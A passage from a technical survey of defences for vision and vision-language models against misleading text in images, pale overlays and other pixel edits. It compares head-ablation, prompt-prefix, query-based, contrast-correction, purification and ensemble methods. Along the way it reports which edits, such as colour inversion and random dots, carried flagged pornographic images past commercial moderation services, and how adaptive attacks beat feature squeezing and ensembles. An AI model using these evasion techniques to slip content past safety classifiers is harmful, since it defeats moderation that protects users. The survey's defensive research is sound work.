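| Real photographs with misleading notes or tags (3 sets) | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Digitally added text (10 sets) | 34.6% | 44.2% |
| Clean images (10 sets) | 61.6% | 60.9% |

The penalty on clean images is essential. Without it, clean accuracy fell to 55.4%.

Azuma and Matsui also used the prefix, without retraining it, in an object detector built on CLIP. When they supplied the correct boxes around objects, the detector's score on attacked images rose from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with 65.5 on clean images. When the detector had to find the boxes itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

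They report no test of how well the model reads text, but an operator can leave out the prefix when the task is to read. The prefix does not change the image encoder, so the same stored image vectors work with or without it.

### Switching off the parts that carry text

Other defences change the image encoder, which in most CLIP models is a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the picture into square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and adds one more vector, the class token, which becomes a summary of the image. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information between these vectors.

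Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the point at which written words enter the summary. After each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the added word from the class token alone. It did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% accuracy at the end, whereas information about the depicted object built up gradually. This suggested that a few later heads were responsible for the words, and the researchers found them as follows:

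1. Add text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs, and measure how much of each head's attention goes to it.
2. Rank the heads by that share.
3. Starting from the top, stop each head from writing to the class token, and keep it off only if accuracy on attacked images improves.
4. Finish when accuracy on clean images would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

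The procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% in any model. The table compares its results on images with added text to those of a simpler method, which finds the text with OCR and blurs it. The last two columns show how often the model correctly picked the word in an image from a short list.

| CLIP model | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, OCR and blur | Reading before Dyslexify | Reading after |
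|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

On the clean versions of these images, no model lost more than 0.7 points. The largest loss on any clean set was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. The models lose far more of their ability to read text, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using them where reading is useful. An operator who needs both reading and resistance to misleading text can keep an unaltered copy of the model for reading.

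Blurring beat Dyslexify on every model, and using both was almost no better than blurring alone. The test favoured blurring, because the added text was in ordinary fonts that OCR software finds easily. Dyslexify's practical advantage is that it adds no computation per image. Its search for heads takes one to seven hours on a powerful graphics processor, but is only done once.

Dyslexify is better suited to a specialised classifier that never needs to read text in images. On one set of skin photographs, added text cut a medical CLIP model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4% and did not reduce accuracy on the clean photographs.

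In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed individual features instead of whole heads. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as combinations of many separate features. They switched off 495 of 49,152 features, mostly ones that were more active when a picture contained text. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one set of photographs with misleading notes and by 4 to 6 points on two others, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7 points. Adding Defense-Prefix raised the 79% to 88%, so defences on the image side and the caption side can complement each other.

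### Finding the heads in under a minute

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replaced Dyslexify's long search with a calculation that needs only 1,280 unlabelled images with text added at known positions. It examines the heads in the last fifth of the layers. For each head, it draws many random directions in the space of the head's output, on the expectation that some will happen to line up with written text. It then computes, for each direction and each patch,

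g = A(V − F)

where A is the attention the head pays to the patch, V is how strongly the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of V over all patches, weighted by attention. A patch gets a high g if the head attends to it and it contributes more than average.

The head's score for that direction is T / (T + R), where T is the average positive g over patches with text and R is the average over the others. A score of 0.5 means that text matters no more to the head than the rest of the picture. The method averages the scores over directions and images, then selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. It makes the class token attend only to itself in those heads, so the token receives nothing from the patches through them. The calculation takes 8 to 46 seconds, depending on the model.

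The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. The first three columns are for sets of photographs with misleading text, and the last is for a set of clean images.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, as published | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
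| Training-free method | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

Liu, Ye and colleagues report a lead of 6.1 points over Dyslexify, but they limited Dyslexify to a small sample of images. The average lead over the published results in the table is 4.6 points. Dyslexify did better on two of the three sets for ViT-L. PAINT has only 110 photographs, so a gap of two or three points there is a difference of about two or three photographs.

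Even with this defence, the five models answered with the misleading word on 13% to 23% of the RTA-100 photographs. The paper reports no test of how well the models can still read text. Since the method turns off the same kind of attention heads as Dyslexify, operators should expect a similar loss of reading ability until a test shows otherwise.

The method did much less for models that answer questions. On attacked images, it improved seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 by only 0.0 to 1.7 points, although the paper's abstract calls these "substantial gains". Such models usually receive the vectors for all the patches instead of a single summary, so the text can reach the language model by many more routes. Hufe and colleagues expected the same difficulty for Dyslexify.

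### When the operator can't open the model

All these methods need a model whose weights the operator can download and run. Switching off heads or features means changing the model's internals, and Defense-Prefix uses a vector that doesn't correspond to any text, so it can't be typed into a prompt. Customers of Google Cloud Vision or a commercial chatbot therefore can't use any of these methods.

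Lu and colleagues' method, QuISE, works through ordinary queries. The model lists the text in the picture and picks out any that might affect its answer. Other software then makes two edited copies, replacing that text with different words unrelated to the question or the picture. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original image.

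Across four test conditions, QuISE raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on attacked images from 72.7% to 85.8% and made only 0.8% of the previously correct answers wrong. Instead telling the model to inspect suspicious text before answering lowered overall accuracy to 71.9% and made 7% of the correct answers wrong.

The second copy is meant to preserve the model's ability to read text in the picture. If someone asks what is written on a sign, the two copies will usually produce different answers, and QuISE falls back on the original. On questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept 40% of its usual score with one edited copy and 80% with two. Losing 20% is still serious for a service that handles receipts or forms. Lu and colleagues did not run the reading test on GPT-4.1-mini. QuISE also needs about six model calls instead of one for a picture with relevant text.

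### Faint text and adaptive attackers

None of these studies tested its defence on faint text. Azuma and Matsui, for example, used letters 20 to 40 points high, with a contrasting outline, on images 224 pixels wide, and the notes in the photographs are easy to read. Lu and colleagues did lower the contrast of some text to see whether this would weaken an attack, but only by about a third.

Even faint text can influence a model. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) varied the opacity of text meant to mislead models that judge whether a picture is AI-generated. The attack success rate was 34% at an opacity of 0.95 and 12.5% at 0.05, where the letters change a pixel by at most 13 of 255 levels. The paper tests no defence at these opacities. Switching off text-carrying heads might work on faint words too, since it doesn't depend on OCR finding them, which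 would be an advantage over blurring. QuISE probably wouldn't work, because it keeps the original answer whenever its OCR software fails to find the text.

The studies report no adaptive attacks either. Anyone could attempt one by trying fifty words in several sizes and positions and keeping whichever works, much as Chen and colleagues did with their automated rewriting. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible for Dyslexify because an attacker can't choose words using gradients, the calculations an optimisation program uses to adjust each pixel, but this kind of search doesn't need gradients. They have also published their altered models, so an attacker could run the search in private before uploading anything. An operator could run the same search first, on the defended model, to estimate the remaining risk more realistically.

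## Cleaning overlays and other edits out of the pixels

Flattening and careful resizing do not remove an edit that is part of the pixels, such as a white layer in a JPEG, a colour negative or random dots. A service can try to reverse such an edit before classification, but it can recover only the original information that remains in the edited pixels.

Commercial moderation services still make mistakes on edits like these. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to services run by OpenAI, Amazon and Google. To compare the three, they submitted 1,000 pornographic images to each service and edited the ones it flagged (912 to 985 images). The table shows how often an edit changed the verdict from unsafe to safe.

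| Edit | OpenAI | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion (a photographic negative) | 8.11% | 43.97% | 6.29% |
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 1.77% | 1.12% |
| Colour channels in a different order | 1.32% | 3.12% | 0.81% |

Amazon's result is worse than it looks. Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any moderation label, so about 420 color-inverted images lost every label. OpenAI's service did worse on other material, with inversion reversing 34.66% of its unsafe verdicts on a set of sexual, violent and self-harm images and 21.47% on a set of memes.

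The study also tested blur and random noise, which can make an image unrecognisable if they are strong enough. To exclude these cases, the researchers used MS-SSIM, a score that compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical. For each image, they used the strongest setting that kept the score above a limit. With a limit of 0.6, random black and white dots got 45.53% of the flagged images past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. They did not apply the limit to the three edits in the table. Alecci and colleagues describe those images as still recognisable, which is easy to believe for a negative, but they report no test with viewers.

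They did not test transparent overlays, so their results can't show whether Google has improved since Borkar and Chen's experiment. They didn't test any defences either.

Subtracting every value in an inverted image from 255 restores the original exactly. It is harder to tell which uploads are negatives, so a service may find it simpler to classify both versions and compare the answers. Reordered colour channels can also be restored, and there are only five wrong orders to try. Greyscale conversion can't be reversed because it discards the colour information.

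### Stretching the contrast back

A white layer at 40% opacity turns an original value B into 102 + 0.6B, which squeezes the range 0–255 into 102–255. Subtracting 102 and dividing by 0.6 reverses this. On the gun barrel, the layer raised the red value from 60 to 138, and the reversal gives (138 − 102) / 0.6 = 60. The squeezed range has only 154 whole numbers for 256 original values, so some restored values are wrong by one level, which should hardly matter to a classifier.

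The service can correct for the layer without knowing its opacity by applying the stretching formula used earlier for faint text to the whole image, taking the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 255. If the darkest pixel in the original was 30 and the layer raises it to 120, stretching takes it to 0 in both versions. A service that stretches every upload therefore gives its model almost the same picture with or without the layer. This also works for a coloured layer if the service stretches red, green and blue separately, although doing so would remove some of the orange from an unedited photo of a sunset.

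Several things can spoil the result:

- One black dot outside the layer keeps the lowest value at 0, and the stretch then does nothing. Ignoring the darkest and lightest 1% of pixels makes this harder, since an attacker would need about 500 dark pixels in a 224 by 224 image.
- A layer at 90% opacity leaves only 26 levels. The restored values are then about 10 apart, and the stretch multiplies any errors from JPEG compression by 10.
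- In programs that blend light intensities, the barrel's red value becomes 175 and black becomes 170, so a plain stretch returns 15 instead of 60.

Histogram equalisation avoids the last problem. It replaces each pixel's brightness with the share of pixels that are at least as dark, multiplied by 255. A uniform layer makes every pixel paler but keeps them in the same order from dark to light, whichever blending method the program uses. Equalising the overlaid image therefore gives the same result as equalising the original, except where rounding has merged neighbouring levels.

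Nobody appears to have published a test of either method on transparent overlays. The nearest evidence comes from fog, which also makes a picture paler and lowers its contrast. Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Image Histogram Matching for Image Classification*, trained a small classifier only on daytime photographs and tested it on 3,000 other daytime images and 1,449 foggy ones.

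| Preprocessing | Daytime accuracy | Fog accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 14.3% |
| ZeroDCE (a learned brightening method) | 76.3% | 7.9% |
| Histogram equalisation | 79.9% | 31.5% |
| Local equalisation (CLAHE) | 82.8% | 38.5% |
| Otsuka and colleagues' learned histogram | 77.6% | 44.2% |

Equalisation more than doubled accuracy in fog and did not reduce it in daylight. Fog probably doesn't account for all of the 14.3%, since the foggy images came from a different collection and the untreated classifier also did badly on that collection's rain and sandstorm images. The learned brightening method reduced accuracy in fog, presumably because foggy images are already too bright.

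### When the layer covers only part of the picture

Someone who wants to hide a gun in a photograph only needs to cover part of the image. If a white patch over the gun takes up 5% of the scene, the rest still runs from black (0) to white (255), so contrast stretching leaves every pixel unchanged. Histogram equalisation also does little, because 95% of the pixels used to compute it are the same as before.

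Uneven layers also seem more dangerous to classifiers. *AdvHaze* (2021) added artificial haze to ImageNet photographs. Haze with a single colour and density setting fooled four classifiers in only 3% to 9% of cases, while haze that varied across the picture fooled them in at least 96%. The researchers optimised the uneven haze using the model's gradients, so a patch made by hand would surely do less damage. Even so, the uniform layers that a simple stretch removes best may be the least harmful.

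The obvious remedy is to correct contrast locally. CLAHE, short for contrast limited adaptive histogram equalisation, is the usual method, and *Contrast Enhancement or Noise Reduction?* (2026) describes its steps:

1. Divide the image into tiles.
2. Make a histogram for each tile and clip its tallest bars, which limits how far the contrast can grow.
3. Equalise each tile separately.
4. Blend the results between neighbouring tiles so that no borders show.

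In a tile that lies entirely under the white patch, equalisation cancels the layer just as it would if the layer covered the whole picture. Tiles on the edge of the patch contain both covered and clear pixels and are corrected less well, so a patch not much larger than a tile could remain mostly uncorrected.

The clipping in step 2 keeps CLAHE from turning a blank wall into speckle, but it also limits how much contrast CLAHE can restore. An overlay with 80% opacity cuts an object's contrast to a fifth of the original. If the clipping allows roughly a threefold increase, the contrast returns to only about three-fifths of the original.

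### Borrowing methods from fog removal

Software for removing haze works on almost the same equation as an overlay. The standard model of haze is

P = tB + (1−t)A

where B is the colour of the object, A is the colour of the haze, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With white haze and t at 0.6, this is the 40% white layer again. Haze gets thicker with distance, though, and has no sharp edges, whereas someone with an image editor can put a layer on a nearby object and leave the background clear. How well these methods would work on an overlay is therefore a matter of inference.

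A classic method, the dark channel prior, relies on the fact that most small areas of a clear outdoor photograph contain at least one pixel that is nearly black in one colour channel. If the lowest channel value in an area is 102 out of 255, the method infers a 40% white overlay and removes it. Because it works area by area, it could in principle detect an overlay that covers only part of the image. It would also mistake snow, white walls and wedding dresses for overlaid areas, because they contain no dark pixels.

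*From Filters to VLMs* (2025) compared the dark channel prior with CLAHE and with neural networks trained to remove fog. The study ran the same object detector, without retraining it, on each method's output and scored the detections by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector identifies and locates objects.

| Preprocessing | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 37.32 |
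| CLAHE | 23.83 | 37.73 |
| Dark channel prior | 23.69 | 35.08 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on other haze | 23.79 | 38.04 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on this simulated fog | 25.57 | 35.63 |
| Same scenes without fog | 25.60 | n/a |

The network trained on simulated fog removed almost all of that fog's effect, but on real fog it gave worse results than no cleaning. A network trained to remove white rectangles might fail in the same way on beige ones or on ovals with soft edges. CLAHE improved results only a little, but it did not make them worse.

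CLAHE produced only a small gain here but a large one in Otsuka and colleagues' study. The tasks and scores differ, but training may also explain the gap. Otsuka and colleagues presumably trained their classifier on equalised images, whereas this detector had never seen any. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, reports a similar pattern. The choice of haze remover made a noticeable difference to a detector trained on clear images, but much less once the detector had trained on cleaned ones. A service that adds contrast correction should expect to retrain its model, which customers of a rented service cannot do.

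Newer networks recover more of the lost accuracy. On driving scenes with heavy simulated fog, *PhysDNet* (2026) recovered 3.12 points of detection accuracy, or 54.9% of the loss caused by the fog, compared with 43.1% for the best competing method. That experiment used only simulated fog, so the doubt about real fog remains. In *From Fog to Failure* (2025), haze removal helped detectors on the dataset used for training but lowered some detectors' scores on other datasets.

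A service could limit the harm by cleaning only the images that need it. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) trained a classifier to sort images by haze density, and it classified 99.8% of 5,000 test images correctly. Those images showed fog with known labels, though, and a pale patch on one object is a different pattern. The service would have to train its own detector on patches, and also on snow and glare so that it learns not to flag them.

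### Removing watermarks and painting over gaps

Watermark removers look for a mark in a particular place rather than a veil over the scene, so they are better suited to logos and patches. Many then use inpainting, in which a model fills a region with plausible content. Robinette and Johnson (2025), in *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation*, combine these two steps to remove both opaque and transparent marks without a clean copy of the picture. They report up to 50.8% better removal than earlier methods. *Bridging Knowledge Gap Between Image Inpainting and Large-Area Visible Watermark Removal* (2025) also builds on an inpainting model, because a large mark can hide so much of the background that the software has to reconstruct it.

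For moderation, filling in the area under an overlay could be worse than leaving the overlay alone. If a pale patch covers a gun, a remover that treats the whole patch as damage may fill it with more of the table the gun was lying on. The picture would look clean, and the model would report no weapon because the gun would no longer be in the picture. A transparent layer leaves a faint image of the gun in the pixels, so a service should use a method that amplifies that image instead of painting over it.

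A user can ask a general image editor to remove the layer. In *MDTD-ArtIR*, Vijendran, Chen and Shum (2026) tested such editors on paintings and photographs under white textured layers, made with the same blending formula as a plain white overlay. They measured how closely the restored pictures matched the originals in PSNR, the decibel score used in the scaling-attack tests, where above 25 was a strong match and below 15 was a failure. Google's Nano Banana Pro averaged 19.7 when the layer's mean opacity was below one third, 13.4 when it was between one third and two thirds, and 9.6 when it was above two thirds.

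Those scores may somewhat understate the quality of the edited pictures, because editors can change a picture's proportions, and a shifted copy scores badly even if every object is there. But Vijendran and colleagues also found changed faces and altered scenes in the worst cases. They did not run a classifier on the results, so the study doesn't show how often an editor would restore a recognisable gun or add one that wasn't in the original.

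An attacker can also design a mark to resist removal. *Beyond Invisibility* (2025) designed such marks to protect copyright. On photographs of faces, its marks lowered one remover's PSNR from 35.2 to 30.3 and another's from 35.3 to 34.0. Two older removers, however, did slightly better on these marks than on random ones.

Some models don't need watermarks removed. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) found that one model's performance on charts fell by 24% with marks scattered across them, 15% with a central mark and 9% with a mark in the corner. Qwen2.5-VL's performance fell little on any of the material and not at all on some of it. A company that processes watermarked documents might do better to switch models than to add a watermark remover.

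### Why compression and blur leave the veil in place

JPEG compression, blurring and reduced colour depth are popular defences against norm-bounded attacks because they are fast and destroy fine noise, but destroying fine noise does not remove a white layer.

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as an average plus a set of waves. It then rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of some step, with larger steps for finer waves. Faint noise is mostly weak, fine waves, which round to zero. The 40% white layer raises each block's average and multiplies the strength of every wave by 0.6, and rounding doesn't undo either change.

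Compression can make the layer more effective. With a rounding step of 20, a wave of strength 15 rounds to 20 and survives. The layer reduces its strength to 9, which rounds to 0, so the model loses detail it would have received from the unedited photograph.

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so it leaves a constant veil unchanged and softens the object underneath. A median filter also leaves the veil, but it is well suited to removing the random dots that got past all three moderation services. In a window of nine pixels, at least five would have to be altered before the median could be an altered pixel. If an attacker changes 10% of an image's pixels at random, that happens in fewer than one window in a thousand. At 30%, it could happen in up to a tenth of them. These figures come from arithmetic alone, and a service would still have to check how much the filter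 blurs its ordinary images.

Reducing the colour depth rounds every value to one of a few levels. This removes small variations, but it can either erase faint text or make it clearer. With eight levels per channel, letters at 240 and a background at 250 both become 255, so the text disappears. Letters at 230 on a background of 240 become 219 on 255, which more than triples the contrast.

In published tests, JPEG compression weakened an attack that used optimised noise but did not stop one that made larger changes to the image. It consistently weakened the noise attack in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026). *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used an image generator to make larger changes and attacked two models that control robots. Even after very strong JPEG compression, the attack succeeded 90% and 100% of the time,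 and after reduced colour depth and added noise it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Without any attack, the two models failed 23% and 14% of the time.

The most direct evidence on overlays comes from an older study, *Adv-watermark* (2020), which placed semi-transparent logos on photographs and used a search program to choose the position and opacity that best fooled the classifier. The study then applied JPEG compression, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image, and a network trained to remove adversarial noise. Between 82% and 100% of the logo attacks still worked, compared with 8% to 42% for two other attacks that used altered pixels or computed noise. The logo rates are higher than some of the study's rates without a defence, so they probably count only images that had already fooled the classifier. A plain veil lacks a logo's edges and lettering, but it should be even harder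 for these methods to remove.

No simple filter removes the smooth part of a picture, because low frequencies, the broad changes in brightness, carry much of the information in natural images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) argues that a model can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than these broad changes. In that study, training a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog lowered the model's accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) found a similar gap with a learned cleaning step, which added 20 points of accuracy on images with random dots and only 4 on images with reduced contrast.

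*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) removed the lowest frequencies altogether, which improved accuracy in light fog by up to 40%. This would remove the brightness that a white layer adds, but it would not restore the object's contrast. Removing these frequencies also discards real information about the scene, and the study found that a model that relies on fine detail instead becomes more vulnerable to blur.

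### Regenerating the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is the most ambitious of these methods. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by gradually removing the noise. To purify an upload, the service adds enough random noise to obscure an attacker's changes, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. The result should resemble the model's training images, without the attacker's changes.

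Noise hides fine patterns much better than smooth ones. Suppose the added noise typically changes a pixel by 60 levels. It hides a computed pattern that shifts individual pixels by 8 levels, but not a white patch covering 100 by 100 pixels, because random noise cancels out over a large area. The average over those 10,000 pixels is off by only about 60 / √10,000 = 0.6 levels, while the layer on the gun barrel raised the red value by 78. A pale patch is therefore still clear in the noisy image, and the diffusion model will probably reproduce it.

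More noise would eventually hide the patch too, but it would hide the gun first or at the same time. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), a study of training on damaged images, likewise reports that added noise masks blur well, but that colour shifts, lost contrast and fog-like veils are harder to mask. *NADD* (2026) reports that in purification generally, low noise keeps ordinary images usable but weakens the defence.

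*Back to the Source* (2022) tested two cleaning methods, DiffPure and DDA, on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including fog and reduced contrast. DiffPure adds noise to the upload and then removes it to produce a new image. DDA, which the paper introduces, also keeps the new image close to a blurred copy of the upload, and averages the classifier's answers for the upload and the new image. The table gives results for ResNet-50 at the highest level of damage.

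| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 18.7% | n/a |
| DiffPure | 16.8% | 31.7 |
| DDA | 29.7% | 13.5 |
| DDA with faster sampling | 27.0% | 2.4 |

DiffPure was worse than no cleaning, and with four newer classifiers it lost 8 to 13 points. DDA's gains came mostly from noise and other fine damage. DDA still failed on fog and contrast changes, and only averaging in the classifier's answer on the original image prevented large drops. These failures follow from DDA's design, because it is meant to reproduce what remains in a blurred copy of the picture, and that includes a veil such as fog.

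The study did include one kind of transparent overlay, the see-through text watermark that ImageNet-W puts on each photograph. *SwordBench* (2026) describes this watermark as clearly visible without obscuring the object's structure. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-W from 47.4% to 58.3%. Letters have thin strokes and sharp edges, which diffusion can remove, so the result is encouraging for text and logos but is little evidence of how well DDA would handle a plain white patch.

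Purification can also damage ordinary images. Chen and Lu (2025) report in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* that DiffPure reduces ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 80.85% to 70.01%. Their own purifier, a network that learns to reverse computed attacks directly, reduced accuracy by only about 3 points. When they changed the photographs' colours, accuracy fell roughly twice as much with the diffusion methods as with theirs. They suggest that a diffusion model shifts unusual colours towards those in its training images, while classifiers often train on altered colours and can cope with them. A diffusion purifier might therefore make a recoloured upload harder to classify.

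*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that purification removes both low- and high-frequency attacks. But those attacks were computed perturbations, which depend on precise values and may stop working after a slight disturbance. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers seldom restore the original image and more often smooth the perturbation into something less harmful. A white patch works by making the object faint, and smoothing the patch does not make the object clearer.

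The times in the table were measured on a graphics card released in 2018, and newer ones are much faster. A site with a million uploads a day would need about 370 of the 2018 cards running constantly for DiffPure, or 28 for the fastest version of DDA. Otsuka and colleagues' histogram correction took 1.5 milliseconds per image on one thread of an ordinary processor, so one thread could handle the same million images in 25 minutes.

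## Comparing the answers of several models or several versions of an image

A service that cleans an uploaded image can classify it before and after cleaning and compare the answers, even if it doesn't know whether the cleaning helped. If the model finds no weapon in the original but a clear one after a contrast stretch, the image should be checked further. This kind of ensemble check has two designs. One runs a single model on several versions of the image, such as the original, a contrast-corrected copy, a blurred copy and a copy with its text masked. The other runs several models on the same image.

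Comparing several versions of an image helps only if at least one version undoes the manipulation. A contrast stretch may undo a white layer, and masking the text undoes a typographic attack, but blurring does little against either. Comparing several models helps only if at least one of them can classify the manipulated image correctly without such changes.

Comparing versions also gives a clue to why the answers differ. If only the masked copy gets a different answer, the text determined the original answer. Relying on the text isn't always a mistake, since a hateful meme may be a harmless photograph without its words.

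### Rules for combining the answers

Suppose a model returns these scores for a pistol under a white layer:

| Version | Weapon | Tool | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Contrast-corrected | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blurred | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A majority rule lets the picture through because two of the three versions are classified as "tool". Averaging also lets it through, with a mean weapon score of 0.37. An any-alarm rule with a threshold of 0.8 blocks it because one version scores 0.85.

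A distance rule adds up the differences between two rows. For the original and the contrast-corrected copy, this gives 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.20 = 1.50, on a scale from 0 (identical scores) to 2 (complete certainty about two different labels). The blurred copy is 0.10 from the original. The check flags the image if the largest distance from the original exceeds a threshold.

The distance rule detects inconsistency between versions rather than banned content, which is what the any-alarm rule detects. A pistol in plain view gets much the same scores in every version, so the distance rule doesn't flag it and the service has to rely on the label. The distance rule would flag a picture whose label changes from "hammer" to "kettle", even though a weapons filter doesn't need to block it.

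Averaging also lets an attacker concentrate on one member of an ensemble and push its score so high that it dominates the average, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They instead use a median or a similar rule that ignores extreme scores. But in the table the extreme score is the correct one, so a median would miss the pistol. If the main concern is missing a weapon, a service should act on a single answer that differs from the rest and accept more false alarms.

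A service can set the threshold for a distance rule using only clean images. It computes the largest distance for each image and picks the value that only, say, 5% of the images exceed. Adding another version can raise an image's largest distance but never lower it, so the threshold may have to rise to keep false alarms at 5%. If the added version exposes no attacks itself, the higher threshold can make the check miss more attacks than before.

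### Feature squeezing

The classic check of this kind is feature squeezing, which removes detail that a classifier shouldn't need. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) presented it in *Feature Squeezing* at the 2018 NDSS security conference. For colour photographs, they made three copies: one with 32 levels per colour channel instead of 256, one with a median filter, and one with a smoother that averages similar patches from a wider area. They then applied the distance rule, with a threshold meant to keep false positives below 5%.

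They tested it on eleven kinds of computed attack, but did not run every kind on every set of images. The detection rates include only attacks that had fooled the classifier.

| Images | Threshold | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) | 1.14 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.21 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

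Squeezing a black-and-white digit changes almost nothing, so the threshold for digits can be very low. On ImageNet, however, one in twelve clean photographs scored above 1.21 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The false-positive rate missed its target, perhaps because Xu and colleagues had only about 450 clean photographs to set the threshold.

Reducing the false alarms meant missing more attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.40% on digits, the check caught 79% of successful attacks, and at 1.28% on the tiny photographs it caught 62%. Adding more versions helped little. On ImageNet, the median filter alone detected 81.6% of attacks, about four points fewer than the three copies together.

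The check did worst against two older, cruder attacks, catching 43% of one and 64% of the other on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can remove. A white overlay is an even larger change, and it survives both blurring and reduced colour depth. The model could therefore give the same wrong answer for every copy, and the distance between its outputs would be close to zero. To catch overlays, a service should keep the comparison but replace the squeezed copies with contrast-corrected ones, and measure how well this works on its own images.

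### When the attacker knows about the comparison

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked an early version of feature squeezing by searching for images that fooled the classifier while keeping the distance below the threshold. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. On digits, it needed a change about 23% larger than the one needed to defeat colour reduction alone, while on colour photographs it needed no extra change.

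They also attacked an ensemble of 21 digit classifiers, most of which specialised in telling particular digits apart. For every image, they got all the classifiers that could vote for their chosen digit to do so. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't rule out manipulation by an attacker who has prepared for that check.

In their last test, He and colleagues combined three detectors from unrelated research and rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm. The smallest successful change grew from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, and was still invisible. They attribute this to overlap between the detectors, since images built to get past one also got past another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

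Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on feature squeezing with their own digit classifier and a much stricter threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels freely, but on 1% when no pixel could change by more than 30% of the full range. A service can't count on that limit against overlays, because a white layer at 40% opacity changes a black pixel by 40% of the range. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks also got past feature squeezing with little visible distortion.

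Later designs used more versions of each image. *ATHENA* (2020) trained a separate classifier for each of many transformations and combined their votes, after finding that two or three transformations seldom work against every kind of attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave one classifier a stack of copies of each image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, with random noise and shifts. They also combined predictions from the model's inner layers, because an attack that changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" often leaves the inner layers' predictions closer to "dog". They reported that, without adversarial training, the model correctly classified about 72% of attacked images from CIFAR-10 and about 48% from the harder CIFAR-100, which was close to the best results at the time.

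This defence was much less accurate against an attack designed for it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran the standard test on the published code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They suspected that the random noise and the unusual combination rule were only preventing the standard test from working out how to change the pixels. So they built their attacks against a copy that used a plain average, repeated the calculations over many random runs, and then tried the attacked images on the real defence. Its accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These are the corrected figures, published after Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the report that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

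All these attackers computed their changes from the model's gradients. Someone with an image editor would have to use trial and error to find an overlay that fools every version. That probably takes more tries than fooling one model, so limiting retries should make an ensemble check more effective.

### Checking one vision task against another

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared two models with different tasks. An object detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmenter marks the exact pixels that each object covers. They scored the agreement as

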